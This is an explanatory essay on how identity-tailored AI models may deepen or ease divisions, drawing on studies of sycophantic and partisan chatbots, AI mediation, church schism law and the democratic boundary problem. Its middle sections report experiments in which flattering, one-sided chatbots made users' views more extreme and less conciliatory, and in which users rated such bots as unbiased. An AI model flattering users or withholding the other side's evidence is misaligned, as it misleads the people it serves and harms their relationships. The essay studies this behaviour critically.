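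In *Diversity, Violence, and Recognition*, King and Samii (2020) studied what happened when governments in countries affected by conflict recognised ethnic groups in their constitutions and peace settlements. Recognition generally went with less violence, healthier economies and more democratic politics, mainly where the leaders came from the largest group. Their cases include Burundi, which reserves 60 per cent of government posts for Hutus and 40 per cent for Tutsis, and neighbouring Rwanda, which took the opposite course after the 1994 genocide and removed ethnicity from identity cards. Killers had used those cards to identify Tutsis, so recording ethnicity can be dangerous even if it doesn't harden the groups.

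These results can be reconciled with Lieberman and Singh's because the two studies covered different sets of countries. Lieberman and Singh compared countries of every kind, including many where ethnic divisions might never have become important. King and Samii studied places where people had already fought over those divisions, so recognition had less room to harden them and more damage to repair. Governments also choose when to recognise groups, and may do so mainly when peace is already likely, which would make recognition look more effective than it is.

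A simpler argument for counting is that nobody can correct a disadvantage they can't see. Suppose the 1,000 vegetarians, including the twenty with a nut allergy, rate their assistant's recipes. If 950 of the other 980 approve but only two of the twenty do, overall approval is 95 per cent. A provider that doesn't record allergies would see only that figure and miss that 90 per cent of the people most at risk are unhappy.

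American civil rights groups have made this case about race. The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2014) devoted a chapter of its census report to the "essential role" of racial and ethnic statistics in pursuing civil rights. The Washington Times (2014) reported that when census officials considered merging the questions on race and Hispanic origin, such groups warned that the change could skew the distribution of aid and the enforcement of discrimination law. According to Appiah, the government had helped create the categories these groups were defending.

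Refusing to count a group can also inflame tensions. Myanmar's 2014 census, its first in over thirty years, used an official list of 135 ethnic categories that ethnic leaders disputed. A few days before it began, the government broke a promise and refused to count anyone who gave their ethnicity as Rohingya. *Counting the costs* argues that the census inflamed ethnic and religious tensions. Critics of counting could blame the list, but the Rohingya wanted the census to count them as Rohingya.

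### Labels on a private profile

How much of this applies to AI models depends on what a provider does with its labels. If it published a list of recognised groups and gave each a share of the training weight or seats on a panel of raters, it would create something like Bosnia's upper house on a small scale. Leaders could campaign over their group's share, and people who fitted no listed group would have a grievance. The stakes would be much lower than in a country recovering from war, so the likely harm is closer to campaigns to register under the right label than to violence.

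A label stored in a user's profile differs from an official category. Nobody can rally supporters around a total that the provider never publishes, and users can't take pride in a category they don't know they are in. The provider can also delete the category overnight, whereas Bosnia would have to amend its constitution to remove one. But deleting the label doesn't undo what the model learned in training, and the model may still guess a user's group from how they phrase a question.

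Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge how they are classified. Sejdić and Finci could go to court because the rule that excluded them was public. Someone whose assistant treats them as a strict vegetarian may notice only that it never suggests an omelette, so they can't correct the label. The label may still change what they do. If they cook what the assistant suggests, the provider's records will show a person who never eats eggs, and the label will seem right. People in Hacking's examples usually know how others have classified them, but this loop can occur without that knowledge, as long as the assistant acts on its guess.

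The census studies compare countries, not individuals, so they can't show how strong such a loop would be. A provider could measure it by showing a random half of users the label it holds for them and, separately, letting the assistant act on the label for a random half. If users who saw their label drifted towards their group's typical requests, that would suggest people were adopting the category. If users who never saw it drifted just as far when the assistant acted on it, the assistant's suggestions would be enough to cause the drift.

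## What identity-tailored AI does to divisions among its users

Researchers have not yet run that experiment on a real service, but they have run many shorter ones in which people talk to a chatbot and then answer questions about politics, immigrants or a quarrel of their own. Some conversations pushed people further apart and others brought them closer. The results are easier to reconcile when we separate them by the kind of division the researchers measured and what they told the chatbots to do.

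Groups can divide in at least three ways. Their opinions can move apart, as when relaxed vegetarians want more eggs and strict ones want none. Hostility between them can grow even if nobody's opinion has changed. People can also identify more firmly with their group, so that "relaxed vegetarian" becomes part of how they see themselves.

Researchers usually measure hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is a person's rating of their own side minus their rating of the other side. If a relaxed member rates relaxed vegetarians at 75 and strict ones at 30, the gap is 45. It shrinks to 40 if she rates the strict members 5 points higher or her own side 5 points lower. The second change could make her more likely to leave.

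Many studies express the size of an effect in standard deviations, as

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_C$ are the averages of the treated and comparison groups and $s$ is the usual spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 puts the average treated person above 58 per cent of the comparison group, and a $d$ of 0.5 puts them above 69 per cent.

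The conversations also differ. Suppose a relaxed member asks whether strict vegetarians have a point about eggs. An assistant that agrees with relaxed members might list only the reasons the strict vegetarians are wrong. A chatbot playing a strict vegetarian would explain the objection, and a mediator would look for a rule both sides could accept. There is little reason to expect these three answers to affect her in the same way.

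### Chatbots that take the user's side

The clearest evidence of harm is about opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Brief conversations with a sycophantic (flattering and overly agreeable) chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect.

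*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The model either affirmed their view of gun control, questioned it, discussed the topic without special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs instead. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts did most to make attitudes extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

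*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion. People used AI to read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Slanted information strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. An assistant that knows a user's group may therefore do more harm by leaving out the other side's evidence than by praising the user's questions.

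Users are unlikely to report the problem. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. A provider that trained on these ratings would probably reward the behaviour that made users' attitudes more extreme.

These chatbots agreed with each person's own views rather than with their group's. In the earlier example, members of one society wanted egg policies of 5, 6 or 10, averaging 7. Flattery might push each member outward, while an assistant that treated everyone as a typical member might pull them all towards 7. If each moved halfway, they would want 6, 6.5 and 8.5. Their average distance from the strict society, which wants 2, would still be 5, but the members closest to the strict side would have moved away from it. The experiments on flattery don't show which of these would happen.

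*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines quarrels between individuals. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In the most realistic of the paper's three experiments, 800 participants discussed a past conflict of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. The flattered participants rated themselves about 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

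The effects were larger among 1,605 people who only imagined being in a conflict, at 1.6 to 2.1 points on feeling they were right and 1.0 to 1.3 on willingness to make repairs. But here the flattering reply was compared with one that sided with the other person, so some of the gap may come from criticism changing minds. In the 2025 preprint of the same research, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the loss of goodwill. Two vegetarians who each consulted a flattering assistant after an argument might both come back less willing to apologise. The experiments did not test whether they would also think worse of each other's society.

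### Sharper politics in politer language

Laboratory studies can miss what happens when people use AI to talk to each other. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) compared millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT was released. They scored each comment by whether its words and phrases were more typical of liberal or conservative speeches in Congress.

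After the release, liberal-leaning authors posted more liberal comments and conservative-leaning authors more conservative ones. The average shift was large enough to move the median author on either side into the most extreme 30 per cent of that side. Comments also became less hostile, even though hostility usually rises with ideological distance. The fall in toxicity was large enough to move a median comment to about the 20th percentile.

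Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological shift to AI-assisted comments echoing the posts they answered. Comments with signs of AI assistance, such as greater length and more predictable wording, tended to repeat and reinforce the post's position. This softened some replies to political opponents, but it strengthened agreement among allies more. The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the strongest signs of AI help. Hostility also fell in comments that people seemed to have written themselves, perhaps because they adopted the politer tone of the comments around them.

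The study measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a reply might post a more partisan comment without becoming more partisan. Longer and more formal comments might also score as more partisan only because they contain more of the phrases that politicians use. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the study had no comparison group without access, although Wang and colleagues ran several tests that make the 2022 midterm elections and a general trend on Reddit unlikely explanations.

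### Five days with a personalised assistant

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing personalisation itself. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some participants, the chatbot had a profile drawn from a long survey of their demographics, personality and life events. For others it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest it had neither.

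People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it. Personalisation had less influence here, though it affected how people shared information and sought advice. Researchers who followed only users of a personalised assistant would have wrongly credited personalisation with changes that any assistant produced.

This is limited reassurance about divisions between groups, because none of the study's research questions concerned political opinions, hostility or group identity. Akbulut and colleagues also planned for 380 people in each condition, to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended with about 330. Smaller effects could have gone undetected, and five days is a short time for someone's commitment to vegetarianism to grow.

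### Hearing from the other side

A chatbot can also speak for the people a user disagrees with. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the opposing party. The main outcome was hostility, and four of the five studies tested the effect of the conversation:

| Participants | Conversation | Compared with | Result |
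|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from both parties | 10 minutes | Same people beforehand | 4.3 points warmer ($d$ = 0.37) |
| 679 Democrats | 10 minutes | Chat about cats and dogs | 12.2 points warmer ($d$ = 0.58) |
| 1,069 from both parties | 5 minutes | Chat about cats and dogs | 67% chose to meet an opponent, against 61% |
| 1,104 Democrats | 5 minutes | Chat about cats and dogs | 9.8 points warmer ($d$ = 0.46); 1.0 point after a week ($d$ = 0.05) |

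The study of 1,069 people is the most interesting because it measured behaviour. Participants chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes, and then had to do what they chose. The conversation with the chatbot changed the choice of about one person in 17. The effect is modest, but it suggests that an AI can lead some people towards human contact they would otherwise avoid.

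In the largest study, the warmth had nearly disappeared within a week. Combining that study with a follow-up of the 679 Democrats gave a remaining effect of only 0.12 standard deviations.

The chatbots also exaggerated partisan views. On a five-point scale of concern for buying environmentally friendly products, actual Republicans averaged 3.7, while the chatbot playing a Republican scored 3.1. Democrats still learned from it because their guesses had been further off. Republicans started with a more accurate picture of Democrats, and their guesses improved less. A caricature can help people whose stereotype is even less accurate, but it might mislead someone who already knows the other side well.

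Lira Luttges and colleagues had a language model score the conversations. The chatbots from the other party differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbot mainly in making statements that contradicted stereotypes, and less in friendliness and empathy. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts changed opinions more than validation did. Chatbots that take the user's side and chatbots that speak for the other side may have opposite effects largely because they give the user opposite information.

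### When the AI breaks expectations

Partisans usually expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied party and agreement separately. They assigned 1,983 American partisans to discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to represent their own party or the other one, and that either shared or opposed their position. The table compares each group's change in feelings with the change among people whose chatbot claimed to represent their own party and agreed with them. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the row.

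| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between parties | Warmth to own party | Warmth to other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagrees | −3.1 | −2.3 | about +0.8 |
| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 | −1.0 | +4.3 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.0 | about −0.7 | +2.3 |

Affective polarisation started at 47.5 points, and the largest change reduced it by only about a ninth. The effect of a disagreeing opponent disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The evidence is about hostility, since people's own opinions on the issue did not detectably change in any condition.

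The agreeing opponent narrowed the gap mostly by making people warmer towards the other party, and the disagreeing ally mostly by making them cooler towards their own. For a community, the second effect has drawbacks as well as benefits. If an assistant claimed to speak for relaxed vegetarians and then argued against eggs, a relaxed vegetarian using it might feel less loyal to her own society without feeling any better about the strict one.

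The baseline in this experiment, a chatbot ally that agrees with the user, is roughly what an identity-tailored assistant would be. People who talked to it ended up more polarised than those in the other conditions. But everyone talked to a partisan chatbot, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference came from the agreeing ally increasing polarisation and how much came from the other chatbots reducing it.

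Participants also thought the parties were closer on the issue after meeting an unexpected partner. The estimated distance began at 49.5 points on a 100-point scale and fell by a further 9.6 with an agreeing opponent and 4.6 with a disagreeing ally. The new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, since the researchers told the chatbot to agree regardless of what the other party's supporters really thought. At least a month later, the only main effect that remained was that people who had met a disagreeing ally saw their own party as further from their position.

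They also enjoyed these conversations less, rating their satisfaction 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale with an agreeing opponent and 0.8 points lower with a disagreeing ally. This is a problem for any provider that hopes to use such conversations, because the version that reduces hostility is the one users like less.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 527 Americans either argued for their own view against an AI or played devil's advocate. Arguing for one's own view reduced both affective polarisation ($d$ = 0.21) and distance between opinions ($d$ = 0.20) more than playing devil's advocate did. This may be because people arguing for their own view heard the other side's arguments from the AI, whereas devil's advocates had to think of those arguments themselves and heard the AI defend what they already believed.

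Overall, the AI conversations reduced affective polarisation no more than writing an essay alone did, although only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison is weak. Warmer feelings towards opponents did not bring greater support for democratic norms, and people who argued their own side with the AI were less supportive of those norms afterwards than people who wrote an essay for their own side ($d$ = 0.35).

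### Looking for common ground

A mediator, by contrast, must produce something that people on both sides will accept. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known early trial of one in 2024. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, one model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

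The trial ran in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided on the issue afterwards, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The first drafts weighted majority and minority views roughly by the number of people who held them, and the revisions gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share.

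*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) notes that people who only saw one another's opinions did not converge in the same way, so the mediation seems to have contributed something. But agreement on a statement may not settle the practical dispute. Strict and relaxed vegetarians could all endorse "members should respect each other's choices about eggs" and still disagree about what the assistant should say.

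Later work has questioned whether AI should aim for consensus and whether people want it to run deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation run by AI, especially if they already distrusted AI. The study did not show participants what such a system can produce, so experience might change their minds.

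*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much of participants' time. This could let many more people contribute. But if groups in the 2024 trial became less divided because their members had to read and answer each other's criticisms, using representatives might lose some of that benefit.

A chatbot designed to promote agreement may not be conciliatory. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI or a human mediator prepared people for a negotiation. The AI offered affirmation in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. After talking to the AI, people rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (a rise of 0.20), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (a fall of 0.36). An assistant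 that talks to only one side can easily start taking that side.

### Who counts as one of us

Few of these studies measured identification. The most direct evidence comes from *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), which randomly assigned 658 White Americans to five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot argued that immigrants from Latin America and other Americans were one people, that immigrants could be both Latin American and American, or that the groups were separate. A comparison group talked about technology.

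Both inclusive arguments made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group. The argument for a dual identity also made them more likely to see immigrants as both Latin American and American. Participants who heard an inclusive argument said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but the conversations had no detectable direct effect on behaviour, such as signing up for information from organisations that help immigrants.

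The experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to argue about a boundary can change where people draw it. An ordinary assistant with "vegetarian" in its memory doesn't argue about the boundary, but it may keep suggesting recipes as if the label still applies. Any effect of this would probably take much longer than five rounds to appear.

The dual-identity result still suggests that an assistant serving a split community could usefully describe members of both successor groups as vegetarians who differ about eggs, without asking either side to give up its name. Nobody has tested this on a group after a schism, and the participants were judging immigrants, not former fellow members.

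### Who stays with whom

Huq and colleagues studied actual movement between groups. Their experiment had 711 participants in 80 online sessions, each with several small discussion groups. Participants discussed a controversial subject in four three-minute rounds, and after each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one. Some received suggested messages from GPT-4o.

Under "individual" assistance, the model received only the participant's own stance and instructions to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". Under "relational" assistance, it also received the other group members' stances and tried to acknowledge their points. Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which would be 1 if like-minded people always ended up together.

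Relational assistance lowered this correlation by 0.135 over the session, which was clearly better than no help. Individual assistance had no detectable effect on the correlation, but with it the distance between the groups' average opinions grew by about 0.29 points a round, compared with about 0.11 without AI. Simply telling people to be cooperative did not reduce segregation, so the wording the AI supplied seems to have mattered.

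About a third of participants changed groups after each round, and neither kind of assistance made them more or less likely to do so. Only 6.4 per cent changed their opinion at any point. The AI mostly affected which groups people moved to, much as similarity in the house-sharing experiment affected whom people would leave with but not whether they wanted to split. A community's groups could therefore become more separate even if a survey found no change in opinions.

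This is the closest existing study to a test of identity-tailored AI and group membership, but it is not a close match. The model followed a stance on one issue, not a group label, and the instruction to be divisive was harsher than anything a normal assistant would receive. The participants were strangers who could change rooms freely, whereas people who leave a church or a vegetarian society usually leave friends as well.

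### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies randomised whether an assistant used a person's group label and then followed that person for months to see whether they stayed in the group. Such a study would need at least three versions of the same assistant, one given the user's group, one given personal details but not the group, and one given neither. Without the second version, researchers could not separate the effect of the group label from the effect of being remembered. They would also have to check that the model was not inferring the missing label from what users wrote.

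The study would have to be large, because few people leave a group in any one year. Suppose 5 per cent of members would normally leave, and the group label raises this to 7 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people for each version, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of leaving. That comes to about 2,200, more than twice the total number in the five-day study.

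Members also influence each other. If half of a vegetarian society had an assistant that disparaged strict members, the other half would soon hear about it. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone in a society the same version, but people in one society tend to leave for shared reasons, so each extra member adds less information. With 50 members per society and a correlation of just 0.02 between their decisions, the required sample roughly doubles, to about 4,400 people in 88 societies for each version.

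A provider with millions of users could recruit that many more easily than a university could. It would need to survey people on their opinions, how warmly they felt towards their own and other groups, and how much their group mattered to them. It would also need to record whether people who left a group joined a successor, and to keep contacting people who stopped using the assistant, since those who stayed would probably be the ones it suited.

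## Who may claim to be the group, and who decides

After a split, a provider can record which successor group each former member joined, but it still has to decide which group inherits the old name, the ratings that members gave before the split, and the right to instruct the assistant. Judges have faced a similar problem for more than two hundred years, mostly in disputes over church property.

### Twenty-seven votes and a million pounds

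The Free Church of Scotland began in 1843, when ministers left the established Church of Scotland in a dispute over patrons' power to choose the clergy. They still thought the state should support a national church, a belief they called the Establishment Principle. Thomas Chalmers, their first Moderator, told them they were leaving a corrupted establishment but "would rejoice in returning to a pure one". Cranmer's *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review* describes how judges relied on that speech sixty years later to decide who owned the church's property.

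By then most of the Free Church had joined the United Presbyterians, who opposed state support for churches and took a softer line on predestination, the doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. The Free Church's General Assembly approved the union in 1900 by 643 votes to 27, according to The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904). The minority refused to join, declared itself the Free Church, and sued for everything the church had owned.

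Scottish judges rejected the claim twice, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld it by five votes to two in *Free Church of Scotland v Overtoun* (1904). Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, said that a court should not judge whether a doctrine was sound, only find the original purpose of the trust. People could change their beliefs, but if donors had left money for one object, "their successors have no right to change the object endowed". He also thought the two churches had made their statements of belief elastic enough for each side to keep its own views, without really agreeing on anything.

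Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, asked whether the Free Church had been from birth "a dead branch and not a living Church". He mocked the idea that Chalmers's speech was like a company prospectus on which donors had relied. Lord Lindley, the other dissenter, argued from the founding documents, as the majority had. The church's model trust deed, drafted in 1844, put the trustees under the General Assembly's direction and expressly mentioned future unions with other Christian bodies. The Lord Chief Justice replied that this could not include a union with people who rejected the church's fundamental principles. Cranmer sides with the majority, and the speech leaves little doubt about what Chalmers believed. But the founding documents supported more than one reading, so even a rule of loyalty to them needed someone to interpret them.

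About thirty congregations now owned the property of a national church, which The Spectator valued at well over a million pounds. The magazine called the decision good law and bad policy. A Royal Commission found that the winners could not carry out all the work the money was for. The UK Parliament's *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905* (1905) then set up five commissioners to divide the property in a way they considered "fair and equitable", and barred the courts from reviewing what they did.

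The Act gave a local building to the Free Church if at least a third of the members counted were in that church. The commissioners counted people who had belonged to the congregation on the day before the union, still lived in the district, and now belonged to either church. If a congregation had 300 members in 1900 and 60 of them later died, moved away or stopped attending, the Free Church needed only 80 of the remaining 240 to get the building. By 1908 it had received more than a hundred churches. The merged body, called the United Free Church, got the main college and its library, but had to let members of both churches use the books.

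The founding-text rule has continued to cause disputes. In 2000, twenty-two ministers whom the Free Church had suspended left to form the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing), after a quarrel about discipline more than doctrine, and they also claimed the property. Gau reports in *Recent Ecclesiastical Cases* that a Scottish judge ruled in 2005 that neither side had abandoned the church's founding principles. The rule therefore could not decide between them. The judge declined to divide the property, and the existing church kept it.

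The Free Church later lifted its century-old ban on hymn-singing. According to The Aquila Report's *Battle over Free Church of Scotland Property May Turn over Hymn Singing*, the breakaway church argued that the Free Church had therefore lost its legitimacy, which made a new claim possible. When property goes to the faction that adheres to the founding text, a faction that has lost once has good reason to keep watching the winner for any change.

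### American courts and the true congregation

The U.S. Supreme Court had warned of this danger earlier, in *Watson v. Jones*, from its December 1871 term. The case concerned a Presbyterian congregation in Louisville, Kentucky, that had divided over slavery and the Civil War. The Court said that if judges compared a congregation's beliefs with its founders', "a very small minority" might turn out to be the only faithful members, which is more or less what happened in Scotland a generation later.

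The Court would still enforce a donor's express condition that a building serve a particular doctrine. Without such a condition, control of the property depended on how the church governed itself. An independent congregation's property stayed with its majority, or with its officers if its rules gave them control. If a congregation belonged to a larger church, both it and the courts had to accept the decision of that church's highest body. The highest body in the Louisville congregation's denomination was its General Assembly, so the Court followed the Assembly's decision. It reasoned that people who join such a church implicitly consent to its government.

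In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court went further and barred judges from deciding whether a church had departed from its doctrine. Its 1979 case *Jones v. Wolf* concerned a congregation in Macon, Georgia, that had voted 164 to 94 to leave its denomination. The denomination's regional body declared the 94 to be the "true congregation", but Georgia's courts read the deeds and other legal documents as they would in any property case and gave the building to the 164.

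The Supreme Court allowed this method, known as neutral principles of law, but it sent the case back because the Georgia courts had not explained why the majority represented the congregation. A state could presume that the majority did, unless shown otherwise. But if Georgia law used the denomination's rules to identify a congregation, the courts had to accept the regional body's ruling.

Neutral reading can therefore help find out which rule the members had adopted, but it won't help much if they had adopted none. The choice of rule mattered in Macon, where the 164 won under majority rule and the 94 won under a rule of recognised authority. The 94 were 36 per cent of the voters, so they would also have kept the building under the threshold that Parliament set for the Free Church.

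### Four rules for a divided community's model

The church cases suggest four ways to choose a successor: loyalty to the founding text, majority vote, recognition by an accepted authority, and division by headcount. Suppose the vegetarian society had to apply them when the first thirty of its relaxed members left to found a second society, leaving thirty relaxed and forty strict members behind. The society owned the comparisons its members had made, a set of written principles for the assistant, and the fine-tuned model.

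| Rule | Rating data | Written principles | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Goes to the side that keeps to the purpose for which members gave it | Keep their original meaning | Goes to the side that will run it for its original purpose |
| Majority | Goes to the seventy | The seventy may amend them | Goes to the seventy |
| Recognised authority | Goes to the side the authority recognises | The authority interprets them | Goes to the side the authority recognises |
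| Division by numbers | Each side takes its own members' ratings | Each side takes a copy | Each side takes a copy and retrains it |

The founding-text rule could favour the thirty who left. If the society began as a welcoming place for anyone giving up meat, they could say that a strict assistant betrays the society's purpose. Halsbury's argument about donors also applies fairly well to data. Members who compared answers to help build a welcoming assistant did not agree to let a stricter society use their choices for something else. The rule has the weakness Macnaghten saw, because principles written before anyone sold meat grown from cells may not help decide whether vegetarians can eat it, so somebody has to be able to add to them. The Spectator advised the church to write a power of amendment into its constitution, and the same advice would suit whoever writes a model's principles.

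Majority rule can't settle the dispute until the members agree on what to count. If they count memberships, the old society would get the assistant, since it has seventy members and the new one has thirty. But sixty of the original hundred members were relaxed about eggs, thirty of whom stayed in the old society, so a count of opinions would favor the policy of the people who left.

Recognition by an authority is quick and spares outsiders from judging the argument about eggs. It worked for the Presbyterians because they had joined a church with a written hierarchy of courts. Few online communities have anything similar, so the recognised authority may in practice be whoever holds the password to the account with the AI provider. The argument from implied consent is much weaker there, because someone who clicked "join" on a recipe forum has hardly agreed to let its administrator decide which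 faction is the real community.

Data is easier to divide than buildings because both sides can have a complete copy, but they can still disagree about who must stop using it. If both societies trained on all hundred members' comparisons, both assistants would nearly always permit eggs. If each used only its own members' comparisons, the new society's assistant would still permit eggs, but the old society's would usually forbid them. The strict members therefore want the old society to stop using the leavers' comparisons, while the relaxed members who stayed want it to keep them.

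Nobody can divide the fine-tuned model in the same way, because training blends everyone's choices into the same parameters. The nearest equivalent is to copy the model and retrain each copy. The name is even harder to divide, because two assistants that both claim to speak for "the vegetarian society" would confuse the people who rely on them, so at most one side can keep the name.

For most communities, the most sensible arrangement is probably to let both sides copy the model, let members decide where their own ratings go, and settle the name by a rule agreed in advance. British judges have long been willing to follow such rules. Halsbury quoted an earlier Lord Chancellor's 1813 view that a court would act on a deed that provided for a schism. Members must first decide who may vote on the rule, but if they write it while they are still on good terms, they have a reason to make it fair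 to both sides because they don't yet know which one they will be on.

### A vote needs a list of voters

Suppose the vegetarians vote on whether both societies may use the old name. All the relaxed members are in favour, and all the strict members are against.

| Who votes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The original 100 members | 60 | 40 |
| The 70 who stayed | 30 | 40 |
| The 30 who left | 30 | 0 |

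The result depends on the electorate, and there is a case for each of these electorates. The members could vote on which one to use, but that vote would need an electorate too, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy cannot settle who belongs to the group, because it requires a group that already exists.

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses Northern Ireland to illustrate the problem. A referendum there, or in the whole United Kingdom, could approve the present border. An Irish nationalist would reply that the border had been drawn to produce that result. Both sides could be sincere democrats and still disagree about whose votes should count.

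Arrhenius thinks Whelan expects too much of voting. For Arrhenius, a vote is a practical method for serving some deeper ideal, such as a fair distribution of influence, much as keeping promises can be a utilitarian's rule of thumb for maximising well-being. We can then use the ideal to decide who should vote. This stops the regress for people who share the ideal, but the disagreement with everyone else becomes one about which ideal to choose, and that may be no easier to settle than who should vote.

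### Everyone affected

Arrhenius favours giving people influence over decisions that affect them. Icelanders have no claim to influence the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they do have some claim over hair spray used there if it damages the ozone layer. The principle also explains what is wrong when Americans vote to hold a nuclear test where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. The people in danger have no vote, even though every American does.

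Whelan objected that every decision would need a different set of voters. Arrhenius accepts this as a problem for a voting procedure but not for an ideal, which institutions can only approximate. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), found a deeper difficulty, which is that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, Goodin included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, notes that supporters of a worldwide electorate quickly concede that it is impractical.

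Miller's own objection is stronger, because it would apply even if we had a perfect list of the people affected. Job candidates have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can, however, demand that the committee consider them fairly. *Who Should Decide* similarly separates the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it and what the right answer is.

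Egg farmers, for example, might lose sales if a popular vegetarian assistant discouraged eggs. The developer should protect their interests by making sure the assistant is accurate about eggs, but the farmers have no obvious right to help train it. A person with a nut allergy who eats food cooked from the assistant's recipes has a much stronger claim. Both are affected, so the principle can help a developer find people whose interests it has overlooked, but it is a poor way to decide who gets a vote.

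### Everyone subject to the rules

A narrower principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to a body's binding decisions. Miller argues that it protects people's control over their own lives, since a government could dominate those who must obey it. The principle explains why women should have had the vote when parliaments made laws for them, and why job candidates should not get a vote on whom an employer hires.

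Goodin argued in 2016 that this principle also includes far more people than its supporters expect. States make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to people anywhere in the world, so almost everyone is subject to the laws of many states. Miller replies that a law hardly affects people who would never do what it forbids. That seems right, but it makes the test less clear, because how much a law affects someone is a matter of degree.

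A more serious limit, in Miller's view, is that we can apply the principle only if we already know which body should make the rules. It can settle who should have a say in the vegetarian society while the society governs them, but not whether there should be one society or two. The thirty leavers lose their say as soon as they resign, even though nobody has yet decided how to divide the old data.

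For AI models, the principle mostly distinguishes between uses of a model. Someone who dislikes a recipe assistant can close it, so they are barely subject to it. Someone whose welfare office uses a model to decide their claim has no such choice, so they have a much better case for a say in how it works, whichever community they belong to.

### Communities that can decide together

Miller's alternative starts from what democracy needs to work. He distinguishes the people who take part (the constituency), the area and people their decisions apply to (the domain), and the subjects they may decide on (the scope). He thinks these should fit together in a group whose members can influence decisions equally and feel enough solidarity to accept decisions they opposed. They comply with rules they dislike because they trust others to do the same, and they avoid policies that a minority could not accept.

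Equal influence is easier to achieve over many decisions than over one. If 101 people each vote at random on a series of questions, any one of them will be on the winning side about 54 per cent of the time. But if the same sixty people vote together every time, the other forty never win. Miller therefore wants boundaries around people whose interests overlap in different ways on different questions. A vegetarian society that argued about honey, leather and restaurants, with different majorities each time, could stay together after one side lost a vote on eggs, but a society that argued only about eggs would have a good case for dividing.

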